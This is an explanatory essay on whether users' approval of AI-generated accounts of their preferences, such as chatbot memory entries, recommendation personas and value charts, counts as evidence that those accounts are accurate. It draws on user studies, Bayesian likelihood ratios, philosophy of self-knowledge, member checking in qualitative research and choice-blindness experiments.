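# Can users' endorsement of an AI's account of their preferences be trusted as validation?

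## What is an AI account of someone's preferences, and how much does a "yes" to it prove?

An AI account of a person's preferences is a written or charted description of what that person prefers or values, which an AI system produces from data about them. The data may be choices, edits, conversations or a history of watched videos. Chatbots use such accounts to tailor their answers, and recommendation services use them to pick the next film. There is no record of a person's true preferences to check an account against, so developers and researchers often test it directly by showing it to the person and asking whether it is right. How much a "yes" proves depends largely on how often people would say yes to an account that was wrong.

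Suppose a woman is working through twenty moral dilemmas. For each, she picks whichever of two actions she finds more ethical or understandable. In one, she would rather keep a personal matter quiet than tell her story in public and be admired for it. A statement that she values privacy over recognition then appears under her choice. She thinks it sounds like her and clicks to affirm it.

The case is invented, but its parts come from an experiment. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, put 450 people through such dilemmas, and about two thirds of them also got statements of the form "You value ..." to approve or correct after each choice. The statements come out of a fairly simple calculation. The researchers had a language model list reasons why people might pick one action over another, and then condense those reasons into ten dimensions, among them privacy, moral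 integrity, tradition and financial prudence. A text encoder, a program that turns a passage into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them here), places every action at a point in a space, and each dimension corresponds to a direction in that space. Write φ(a) for the action the woman chose, φ(b) for the one she turned down, and v for the privacy direction. The program computes

u = v · (φ(a) − φ(b)),

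which is large and positive when the chosen action is a good deal more private than the rejected one. It sorts u into one of five bins, each with its own verb, running from "downplay" through "are neutral about" to "prioritize", and it displays the three dimensions on which the two actions differ most.

So a sentence about her character rests on a single pair of actions. The program would print the same line whether she chose discretion to protect a friend or because the public option would have cost money. Wojtowicz and colleagues designed their method with this difficulty in mind. Options differ in many ways at once, so the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered, and asking her is supposed to help determine that.

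Her click is an endorsement, meaning any statement, rating or silence that someone takes to show that the account is right. Accuracy is how closely the account matches her preferences, measured independently of her reaction to it. One such measure is whether the account predicts her future choices.

### From memory entries to value charts

The accounts most people encounter are chatbot memories, short sentences about the user that the system stores and uses in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined chat histories donated by 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained them through their right of access under European data-protection law. The histories of 65 users contained memory entries, 2,050 in total. Only 84 entries (4 percent) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. The study identified these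 requests by searching for trigger words, so it may have missed some that were oddly worded, though probably too few to change the result much.

Much of this unrequested writing concerns what people want. The language model GPT-4o classified 52 percent of the entries as describing the user's state of mind, and 73 percent of those as recording a desire, which includes preferences, wishes and goals. That is about 38 percent of all entries.

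The donated histories predate a change to ChatGPT's memory. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* reported that since June 4, 2026, ChatGPT has updated memories automatically and gathered them into a summary that users can review, which is closer to a written profile than to a list of notes. Google began rolling out a similar summary for its Gemini chatbot in November 2026, according to Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (2026). Recommendation research also uses profiles. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tests plain-language profiles that replace a user's full review history when a model predicts what the user will like. A profile can also be as short as a phrase. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a large video platform where a clustering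 program groups the videos a person has watched and a language model labels each group. A label can be as specific as the title of one Bengali television series.

Value charts express the same kind of inference in numbers. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted for about a month with a companion bot named Day about whatever they liked. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in a standard 57-question values survey as if it were that person. Participants received the resulting chart of 19 values, such as security, tradition and achievement. They also got a graph of the topics they had talked about, grouped by area of life, such as work or leisure, with the chat passages behind each topic.

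### Grounded in the conversation, or true of the person

Dash and colleagues also examined how faithful the entries were, and found that on average 84 percent of an entry's words also occur in the user's history. They describe this as 84 percent of entries being directly grounded in what users had said, although the figure is a share of words, not of entries. The history also includes earlier memory entries, so words that ChatGPT itself wrote about the user count toward the 84 percent. The overlap drops to 47 percent when entries are compared only with the messages that triggered them.

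The researchers also used a more relevant measure, having GPT-4o rate whether each entry followed from the user's history. By this measure, most entries are faithful to that history. GPT-4o rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Some of the low ratings arose because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o did not see.

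An AI's account can be faithful to what a user typed and still be wrong about the user. When one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", but the user may have been making a playlist for someone else. Even an exact paraphrase can mislead. If someone rehearsing for a job interview tells a chatbot that she enjoys networking events, it may store an entry that matches her words but misdescribes her.

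An AI's claim about a user can also be true without being supported by the evidence it was given. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, invented 150 users with 15 attributes each, showed 12 language models just three facts about each user, and set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. A separate judge model classified 35 to 49 percent of the claims about the users, depending on the model tested, as going beyond the evidence. It did so even when a claim matched the user's full profile, because the tested model had seen only the three facts and must have guessed.

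The rate was higher for invented users who fit a stereotype (44.8 percent) than for those who defied one (37.0 percent), and a guess based on a stereotype is most likely to be right about people who fit it. A real user would presumably say yes to a guess that happened to be right, but her yes would not prove that the system had worked it out from her data.

### How people give their approval

Researchers often use rating scales to measure whether users endorse an AI's account of them. In a study by Yun and colleagues, 18 of the 20 participants agreed that their topic graph was accurate. The study treats this as evidence of perceived rather than actual alignment, because a persuasive explanation can sway a participant even if the inference behind it is unsound.

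Wang and colleagues surveyed thousands of users in the United States. Each saw three videos from their own watch history, and those who remembered watching them rated how closely the label summed up the videos' topic. Over 80 percent answered "very closely" or "extremely closely", but a user can agree that a label fits three videos without agreeing that it names one of their interests. When asked how interested they were in seeing more on the topic, 71 percent expressed strong interest.

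Other designs ask for a decision on each statement. In the dilemma study, one group affirmed or removed every inference. Another group saw a five-step scale with a level already selected, which they could change before submitting. A participant who submitted without changing it endorsed the model's guess. In both groups, the responses also updated the preference model, moving its estimate toward whatever the participant had accepted, so a careless yes both spoiled the test result and became data about the person.

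Editing takes more effort. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, users can delete a wrongly inferred dislike from their profile or add an interest in horror films. Similarly, according to OpenAI's help page, users can correct or delete a saved memory, or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again. An edit is decent evidence that the user read at least the line she changed. For the lines she left alone, there is only her silence, which is the last and weakest form of approval.

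An entry that goes uncorrected for months may be right, or the user may never have opened the settings page. Recent changes have made a lack of corrections harder to interpret, because some of what the system remembers may be hidden from users, who then can't correct it. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, the system now infers things about users in the background and revises them over time, and OpenAI acknowledges that the summary page may not capture everything ChatGPT remembers.

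### Four explanations for a "yes"

The woman with the dilemmas affirmed that she values privacy over recognition. The hopeful explanation is that the account is accurate and she could tell that it was. On this explanation, she compared it with what she knows of herself, such as how she feels when someone praises her in front of a crowd, and it matched. People who cite user approval as validation have this explanation in mind.

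The sentence may also be true of nearly everyone. Most people value privacy to some degree, and they can interpret a vague statement in a way that fits them. Psychologists call the readiness to take such descriptions as personal the Barnum effect. In the study by Yun and colleagues, participants rated answers that a model had written from randomly chosen values, and some gave middling marks because the text was general enough to "encompass any kind of value". If the woman is agreeing to a sentence of this sort, she may well be right, but she would also have agreed to one that the program had written for her neighbour.

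She may also have agreed out of politeness, trust or inattention. Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" whatever the question says, and it can happen with any questionnaire, for example when a participant is tired by the fifteenth dilemma. Suggestibility is the readiness to accept an account, accurate or not, because someone presented it as one's own. She shows suggestibility if she affirms the line because the program has just analysed her choices and she assumes it must have found something. A plain survey question about privacy, with no analysis attached, would remove that reason to agree but still leave room for acquiescence. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to report that a choice presented as theirs is not the one they made, suggest that the presentation can matter a great deal.

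The remaining possibility is that she adopted the account when she read it. Perhaps she had never weighed privacy against recognition until she saw the question and the answer together, and she accepted the answer. Yun and colleagues recorded a similar case. A doctoral student had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6 on a survey. The language model, which had found nothing on the subject in his chats, rated it 2 on his behalf and explained that he did not really think about it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." The researchers interpreted this as automation bias, in which a fluent explanation leads a person to doubt his own stance.

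They may be right, but someone who sides with the AI against their own earlier answer can also be correcting a mistake. Another participant sided with the AI on questions about leadership and concluded that she had misread the survey. An observer who sees only the "yes" cannot tell her case from his. More than one of the four explanations can also apply to a single "yes", as when someone in a hurry approves a half-true sentence.

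### The likelihood ratio

Weighing the woman's yes means comparing two probabilities, and the usual way to do so is to divide one by the other:

likelihood ratio = P(yes if accurate) / P(yes if inaccurate).

The top of the fraction is the probability that she says yes when the account is accurate. It will usually be below 1, because people reject accurate descriptions that are unflattering, clumsily worded or about habits they have never noticed. The bottom is the probability that she says yes when the account is inaccurate. Acquiescence, suggestibility and inattention all raise it, as does adoption if accuracy refers to what she preferred before she read the sentence.

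The denominator also depends on which inaccurate accounts we consider. She would probably reject a claim that she craves publicity, but she might well accept a claim that she puts privacy above friendship. The denominator should therefore be an average over the mistakes the system actually makes.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that an account is accurate after a yes equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose an observer starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, and people agree with 85 percent of accurate accounts and 60 percent of inaccurate ones. The ratio is 0.85 / 0.60, or about 1.4, so a yes raises the odds to about 1.4 to 1, a probability of about 59 percent. If people agreed with only 15 percent of inaccurate accounts, the ratio would be about 5.7 and a yes would raise the probability to 85 percent. The table compares these cases with one in which people agree equally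 often with accurate and inaccurate accounts. The numbers are illustrative, and every row assumes that half of all accounts are accurate.

| Agree with accurate accounts | Agree with inaccurate accounts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of accuracy after a "yes" | After a "no" | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 5.7 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 85% | 60% | 1.4 | 59% | 27% | 72.5% |
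| 85% | 85% | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 85% |

Going down the table, overall approval rises while each "yes" proves less. A company that reported only the last column would therefore look best when its users' agreement meant least. In the middle row, a "no" is also more informative than a "yes", because it lowers the observer's estimate from 50 percent to 27, while a "yes" raises it only to 59. Where people agree readily, their corrections are the feedback most worth studying.

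Wang and colleagues' result of more than 80 percent shows the problem in a real survey. They report no ratings of deliberately false labels, so we can't tell how many users would have accepted a wrong one. In a second survey, 57 percent of users preferred the language model's labels to topics from an older method, and another 20 percent rated the two as equal. That helps in choosing between two ways of describing a person's viewing, but it doesn't show how often users would accept a wrong label either.

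Algebra makes the gap plain. If p is the share of accounts that are accurate, a the rate of agreement with accurate accounts and b the rate of agreement with inaccurate ones, then

approval rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

An approval rate of 80 percent is consistent with very different levels of accuracy. The system's accounts could all be accurate, with users rejecting a fifth of them. Half could be accurate, if users accept 95 percent of the accurate accounts and 65 percent of the inaccurate ones. They could even all be inaccurate, if users accept 80 percent of them anyway. Unless we know how often users accept inaccurate accounts, we can't infer accuracy from a high approval rate alone. Measuring that rate takes a deliberate test, such as mixing in decoy accounts written about other people.

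The same arithmetic applies when users say nothing. Suppose one user in ten ever opens the memory page, and those who do correct every mistake and leave every accurate entry alone. Accurate entries then always stay unchanged, and inaccurate ones stay unchanged 90 percent of the time. The ratio of these rates is about 1.1, enough to raise an observer's confidence that an unchanged entry is accurate from 50 percent to 53 percent. For an entry that the page does not display, the ratio is exactly 1.

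Asking the same person again usually adds less evidence than an independent yes would, because whatever led her to click through the question once is likely to do so again. With a likelihood ratio of 1.4, nine independent yeses to the same account would raise the probability that it is correct from 50 percent to over 95 percent, but nine yeses from one person would usually raise it less.

### One "yes" to ten claims

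The discussion so far treats an account as a single claim, but a memory summary or profile may contain dozens. Suppose a summary makes ten claims, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being accurate, and an ideal reader knows which are true and approves the whole summary whenever at least seven are. Her yes raises the probability that any particular claim is accurate from 70 to only about 79 percent. She would approve 73 percent of summaries in which that claim is accurate and 46 percent of those in which it is not, because the other nine often include seven accurate claims. The likelihood ratio for the single claim is therefore about 1.6, even though this reader makes no mistakes. A reader who skims, or who likes one apt line and approves the rest because of it, gives even weaker evidence.

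Profiles can also grow well past ten claims. In a small pilot with two invented users, Sun and colleagues had models update a memory over eight rounds of conversation and told them to keep what they had already stored. Two of the models ended with more than 120 inferred attributes per user. One of them still listed "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who had since described visiting a big city for the first time. A user who said yes to that profile as a whole would have endorsed this claim too.

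Asking about claims one at a time, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did, links each yes to a specific statement. But it also uses up participants' attention. Judging three statements after each of twenty choices takes sixty decisions, and the median session in the dilemma study lasted about fourteen minutes, including the practice round and final questions.

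## Why treat a person's agreement as evidence at all?

The case for trusting a user's agreement starts with the fact that the user has information the AI system lacks. The system has data only on what someone typed, clicked or watched. The woman who affirmed that she values privacy over recognition knew whether she had pictured herself on a stage and hated it, had a friend's secret in mind, or had just clicked on the shorter option. People can often supply such missing context quickly. The ChatGPT user who asked for bands like Nirvana, for example, knew whether the playlist was for someone else.

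She can also run checks that no outsider can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) retells an example by the philosopher Krista Lawlor, in which a mother named Katherine catches herself thinking "have another" beside her son's crib. The thought could be a wish or a daydream. Katherine imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child. Lawlor treats this as inference from evidence, much like working out what a friend wants, but part of the evidence is a feeling that only Katherine has.

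Defenders of endorsement also argue that a user should have a say in what her profile contains, because it affects which films a service offers her and how a chatbot talks to her. This moral argument doesn't require her to judge the profile's accuracy well. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, distinguishes the deference we owe people who speak about their own minds from the special knowledge they have of those minds. A service that lets a user delete entries from a memory page respects her claim to control her profile, even when she removes an entry that is true but embarrassing.

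### First-person authority

If a friend says she is hoping for rain, it would be odd to answer "no, you aren't", because we presume that people are right about their own states of mind. Philosophers call this presumption first-person authority, and they disagree about where it comes from.

One explanation for why we defer to people about their own minds is that they have better access to them than anyone else has. Few philosophers today think this means people can't be wrong about themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more common view is that self-knowledge is more secure than other knowledge of the world, but not certain. A rival explanation, which some attribute to Wittgenstein, is that this deference is a rule of conversation. If that were the full explanation, our habit of deferring wouldn't be evidence that people are right about themselves.

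Richard Moran's explanation rests on agency. A person who is asked whether she believes a war is coming normally thinks about armies and treaties rather than searching her memory for a belief. She answers by making up her mind, and she is responsible for the answer. Moran argues that we couldn't reason without assuming our attitudes follow our reasons, so we are entitled to learn what we think by considering what there is reason to think. Gertler (2018), in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, defends the opposing empiricist view, that knowledge of our own attitudes rests on empirical grounds.

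Moran's account fits some endorsements well. If the woman with the dilemmas stops to consider what is good about privacy and about recognition, her "yes" has authority about what she now thinks, but less about what moved her when she made the choice. Critics of Moran's method point out that considering a question can produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one, and the same could happen with preferences.

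The encyclopedia's example of error is even closer to the case of an AI account. Kate trusts her therapist, so she believes him when he mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Her sincere statement "I distrust my mother" sounds like self-knowledge, but she got the belief from him. Philosophers can defend a strong form of first-person authority by limiting it to what people learn through their own reflection. That limit excludes Kate, and it also excludes a user who agrees with a profile because she assumes the AI must have found a pattern. First-person authority therefore supports an endorsement only if the person compared the account with what she knew from her own reflection, and a click doesn't record whether she did.

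### Detecting a fact or settling a question

People who appeal to endorsement may mean either of two things. The evidential thesis is that the woman had some preference about privacy before she read the sentence, and her "yes" is a sign of what it was. The likelihood ratio measures how good a sign it is. The constitutive thesis is that her endorsement is at least part of what makes the account right.

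Harry Frankfurt gives the best-known version of the constitutive thesis in his work on the will. He describes an addict who craves a drug but also wants not to act on the craving. A system with data only on the man's purchases would write "You want the drug" and predict his next purchase well. He would object that this isn't what he really wants. For Frankfurt, the man identifies with his wish not to act on the craving, which makes that wish his own in a way the craving is not. A description of what he stands for has to be based on what he identifies with, even when he acts against it.

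Iason Gabriel brought a related idea into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right goals or values. In a 2020 paper, he argued that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, not to identify the true moral principles. He was writing about shared principles for AI rather than personal profiles, but endorsement has a similar role in his argument because it gives the principles their legitimacy.

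Victoria McGeer's view falls between the two theses. She argues that someone who says she wants to go to the beach commits herself to acting like a person who wants that, for example by going when she gets the chance. People are good predictors of their own behaviour partly because they can make their predictions come true. A user who endorses "You value privacy" and then lives by it makes the sentence accurate from then on, but her later conduct wouldn't show that the system's account of her earlier choices was correct.

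A developer who offers approval as evidence that an account is right needs to know how often people approve of wrong accounts. Under the constitutive thesis, on which endorsement makes an account right, the developer doesn't need that number but has to show that the person understood the account, had alternatives and would still endorse it after some thought. A tired user clicking "yes" on the fifteenth dilemma hardly meets those conditions. The constitutive thesis also can't validate the system's inference, because a "yes" would make an account right even if the program had picked it at random.

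### Member checking

Qualitative researchers, who study people largely through interviews and observation, have argued about endorsement for decades. In member checking, a researcher shows the people she interviewed a transcript or an interpretation and asks whether it is right. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba recommended this in 1985 to make findings more credible. The reasoning is that the same researcher often collects and interprets the data, so her beliefs can replace the interviewee's in the findings, and the interviewee seems the obvious person to notice this.

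Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Member checking*, describe an unusually careful example. Their team had interviewed 63 people newly diagnosed with melanoma about how they noticed a change in their skin and decided to seek help. The researchers then posted a four-page summary of their findings, with quotations and space for comments, to 50 of the participants. The other 13 had died, were too ill, or had no reliable address. Twenty-eight returned the summary. Most agreed with its statements, and the researchers concluded that the findings had captured participants' experiences.

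The ticks are weaker evidence than they look. One statement was that people "sometimes seem to think" a change in their skin is not serious enough for a doctor, and such a hedged claim is very hard to reject. The team learned more from the written comments. One participant replied "not in my case", and another blamed the rushed atmosphere at the doctor's surgery, a comment that supported a separate finding about how health services discourage patients. Nobody knows what the 22 people who didn't reply thought of the summary.

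Birt and colleagues also discuss Sue Estroff's 1995 concern that patients may accept a researcher's account of them as they would a doctor's decision. Disagreeing is harder still when the researcher is in the room. Some participants disagree anyway. Madill and Sullivan (2017) examined difficult moments in member checks from three psychology projects and found two main patterns, ambivalence and open challenge.

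Researchers still dispute whether member checking, which asks participants to review a study's findings, validates those findings. Thomas, a specialist in research methods, found little evidence that it improved them, though he considers it useful for getting participants' approval to quote them. In *Re-Envisioning Member Checking and Communicating Results as Accountability Practice in Qualitative Research*, Naidu and Prose (2018) defend returning results as part of what researchers owe to the people they study. *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness* argues that member checking can make research both more rigorous and more ethical.

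Much of the disagreement comes from using one procedure for several purposes. An interviewee can correct a misheard word or a wrong date, but she is poorly placed to confirm a theory that the researcher built from sixty other interviews. She may also strike out a passage because it makes her look bad, which shows how she wants to appear but not whether the passage is accurate. Users reviewing an AI's profile of them are likely to mix corrections and wishes in the same way.

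### The patient's "yes" in psychoanalysis

An older version of this dispute arose in psychoanalysis, where analysts tell patients what they have repressed, such as a forgotten jealousy of a younger brother, and expect them to resist the interpretation. Freud's *Constructions in Analysis* (1937) opens with a well-known scientist's complaint that analysts play by the rule "Heads I win, tails you lose". By this rule, the analyst takes a patient's agreement to show that the interpretation is right, and takes an objection as a sign of resistance, which also shows that it is right.

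The scientist objected that neither answer could count against the analyst. Freud replied that a good analyst takes neither answer at face value. A "yes" may be sincere, but it may also mean nothing, or conveniently help the patient hide something more painful. It gains value only when the patient then produces new memories that complete and extend the interpretation. A "no" is just as ambiguous, and the safest conclusion is that the interpretation is incomplete.

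Analysts still relied on this test thirty years later. Gagnon (1967) reports that they commonly believed that incorrect interpretations do no harm because they "fall on barren ground", and that a correct one brings up more repressed material. He also mentions that analysts give their patients unconscious cues, which is a problem for the test.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum developed that objection at length in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). A patient who depends on an analyst learns what the analyst expects. Suggestion can then produce both the patient's agreement and the later dreams and memories that seem to confirm the interpretation. Freud's answer, as Grünbaum reconstructed it, was that a false interpretation might win the patient's assent but couldn't cure the neurosis, because only insight that matches what is real in the patient does that. Successful treatment would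 then be evidence for the interpretations. Grünbaum replied that neurotic patients also recover without treatment and under rival therapies, so recovery doesn't show that the insight was true. He concluded that psychoanalytic theory needed support from studies outside the consulting room.

A chatbot could apply a version of Freud's test by asking the woman for an occasion when she put privacy first, and counting her agreement only if she could name one. She probably could, but she could probably also name an occasion when she enjoyed praise if the chatbot had told her that she values recognition. Both memories might be real, but which one she reported would depend on what the chatbot asked. Asking for examples helps only if people find it harder to supply them for wrong accounts than for accurate ones.

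### Four identical pairs of stockings

Grünbaum worried about the influence of an authority. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people misdescribe themselves even when nobody has suggested anything. In a shop, under the guise of a consumer survey, they showed 52 passersby four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. The passersby chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

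In a second experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named examples of various products. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, from 10 to 20 percent on average. When asked why they had answered "Tide" for a detergent, students said things like "My mother uses Tide". Even if that was true, it may not have been why they thought of Tide.

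Nisbett and Wilson argued that people rarely observe the causes of their judgments and instead infer them from a theory, usually one that everyone around them shares, about what would be a sensible cause. Their reports are accurate when the real cause happens to be a plausible one, as when someone says he dislikes a stranger because the stranger just hit him.

The experiments have limits, several of which the researchers acknowledged. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several influences, so a shopper who named another could have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

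The most important reply is that the shoppers were wrong about why they chose but may still have known what they had concluded. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson conceded part of this in the original paper. They wrote that people have private knowledge, including what they are attending to and feeling, and that nearly all psychologists and philosophers would say people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. In 2002 Wilson went further and wrote that the argument had been wrong about responses that the conscious self causes.

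### How well people know their own priorities

Knowing how much weight one gives to one thing over another falls between knowing what one likes and knowing why one chose, and it matters a great deal for AI accounts of preferences. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured this knowledge directly in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. They then stated how much each attribute had counted. The researchers fitted mathematical models of choice to each person's decisions and compared the weights from the best-fitting model with the weights the person had reported.

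The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists' average guess was 0.44.

Participants might still have produced these results as Nisbett and Wilson's explanation suggests, by looking back at their choices and applying a common-sense theory. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People evidently had information about their own priorities that observers did not get from seeing their choices.

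But the study doesn't show that people know their priorities better than an AI system could. It measured accuracy against a model fitted to participants' choices, so a system given a hundred well-designed choices would score very well. A person's advantage should be greatest when the system has little data, as in the dilemma study, where each sentence was based on a single pair of actions. Individual accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how introspective people consider themselves did not predict who would be accurate. Finally, the participants produced their own weights. Agreeing with weights someone else has written is easier, and people could be swayed by the weights they are shown.

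### Facts, likes, priorities and reasons

Suppose a person says "yes" to this profile: "You are a vegetarian who loves Thai food, cares more about price than service, and stopped going to the restaurant on the corner because the waiters were rude." That "yes" covers four kinds of claim, and the person can judge some better than others.

A user is the best judge of whether she is a vegetarian. If she read the claim carefully, her correction should normally override the system's guess. Facts about frequency are an exception, because a bank statement is probably a better record of how often she eats out than her memory is.

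She is also well placed to say whether she loves Thai food, at least the dishes she has tried. Nisbett and Wilson's concession about evaluations applies here. The stocking study is still a reason for some caution, because the order of the display changed the judgments themselves. She may sincerely report a liking that she has only just formed and no longer have it next week. Her word is weaker evidence about a dish she has never tasted.

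Morris and colleagues' results suggest that many people can judge claims about their priorities well, such as how they weigh price against service, when they have made many similar choices and the attributes are concrete. It is harder for a person to judge a claim that she puts loyalty above honesty, since she may seldom have had to choose between them.

Her agreement is worth least as evidence for the claim about the waiters, because that claim gives a reason for what she did. She knows that she stopped going and may well remember the rudeness. But she may not know whether the rudeness was the cause or whether, for example, she had moved to an office across town at about the same time. People in Nisbett and Wilson's studies got this kind of question wrong. If Nisbett and Wilson were right that people judge reasons by plausibility, a "yes" mostly shows that the reason sounds sensible, and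 a language model trained on human writing should be very good at producing such reasons.

This is a problem for the dilemma study because its value dimensions began as a language model's list of reasons for choosing an option. When "You value privacy" appears just after a choice, it can be read as describing a lasting priority or as explaining that choice. The woman's agreement is better evidence that she has the priority than that it explains her choice, but she may have been agreeing with the explanation.

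### Approval in the moral graph study

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) made endorsement central to a proposal for alignment. They recruited 500 people who represented the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three contentious questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone began with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask about choices the person had made and what they had paid attention to.

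The model used the interview to draft a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to when choosing. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied with it, and 97 percent reached that point. They then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and voted on whether the character had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. They call the resulting map the moral graph and propose it as a target for training AI models.

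In a survey afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt that the process had represented them well, and 89 percent agreed that their value had a fair position on the map. Klingefjord and colleagues took such answers mainly as evidence of legitimacy, meaning that the people an AI system affects recognise and endorse the values behind it. That claim is close to the constitutive thesis, and approval is the right kind of evidence for it.

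They also argued that because a card lists what someone attends to in real choices, it is harder to get people to claim values they have never used. This claim about robustness needs more support. As evidence, they reported that participants who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else. But people who can edit a card until it satisfies them will usually end up satisfied, whether or not they choose in the way it describes. Participants also reported having a better idea of what mattered to them after the interview than before, so the interview may have shaped the values it recorded.

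When participants selected the values that would be wise to apply to their chosen question, they picked cards written for that question 38.2 percent of the time and cards written for a different question 38.3 percent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues concluded that the values generalise to new situations, but cards agreeable enough to suit almost any situation would produce the same numbers.

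The votes on wisdom are the most open to suggestion, because the researchers had GPT-4 write each story so that the change would seem like a plausible gain. They acknowledge that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people, and they suggest using real stories from participants' conversations instead. One direct test would be to write each story in both directions, show each version to different people, and count how often a majority calls the character wiser in both versions.

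## What did the choice blindness experiments find?

Choice blindness experiments test how often people approve a false record of what they prefer. A researcher watches someone make a choice, secretly swaps the chosen option for one the person turned down, and asks them to explain why they chose it. The researcher knows the record is false, so they can count how many people object.

### Two faces and a card trick

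*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced the procedure with 120 participants. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter laid both pictures face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice.

In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter gave the participant the picture they had not chosen. Each photograph had a card showing the other face hidden behind it. The experimenter slid that card over while covering the original with a sleeve, which took about two seconds. For comparison, participants also gave reasons in three rounds without a switch.

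Participants objected at the time to 46 of 354 switches, or 13 percent. Some had two or five seconds to look at each pair, and others had unlimited time. Those with unlimited time caught more switches, but no more than 27 percent even when the two faces looked quite different. Across the whole experiment, people were no better at catching switches between dissimilar faces than similar ones.

Before revealing the switches, the researchers described a similar experiment to participants who had shown no suspicion and asked whether they would notice a switch. Among those who had missed all three switches, 84 percent said they would. A user's confidence that she would spot a mistake in her profile may be just as unreliable.

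### Explaining a choice one did not make

In a study by Johansson and colleagues, participants explained choices they had never made much as they explained their real ones. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores did not differ. Explanations after a switch were about as long as ordinary ones, and participants were no more likely to laugh or to give no reason. They questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but in only 5 percent of those explanations.

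Some participants praised a feature that only the switched-in face had. They were clearly confabulating, which means sincerely giving reasons that cannot have been the real ones. Others cited a feature that only their original choice had, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many explanations, like "she has a nice face", could have been about either picture.

*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a follow-up with 80 new participants. The researchers compared 163 explanations of switched choices with 228 explanations of unswitched ones, counting types of words and using a program that measures how similar texts are in meaning. In some sessions the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked for more, which raised the average explanation from 20 words to 97. The researchers still found very few differences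 between the two sets of explanations.

The 2005 paper raises the possibility that people also confabulate when they explain their ordinary choices. The results are compatible with this but don't establish it. Someone holding a photograph can look at it and say what is attractive about the face. Her description may be honest and correct even though it doesn't explain her choice.

In these experiments, people who had accepted a false record of their choices explained it about as well as they explained a true one. So when a user agrees with an AI's account of their preferences, a good explanation of why they agree adds little evidence that the account is accurate.

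### Jam, morals and votes

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) used the procedure in a Swedish supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could switch the contents by turning a jar over. The researchers switched either the jam or the tea for each shopper. After each comparison, the shopper sampled the supposedly preferred jam or tea again and explained the choice.

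Shoppers reported 14.4 percent of the jam switches and 13.8 percent of the tea switches at the time. Even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they reported no more than a fifth of the switches at the time. The researchers had promised half of the shoppers their preferred product as a gift, expecting this to make them more attentive. The gift made no difference for jam. For tea, detection by any measure was lower with a gift (19.6 percent) than without one (46.3 percent). The researchers suspect that some shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed a switch when they hadn't.

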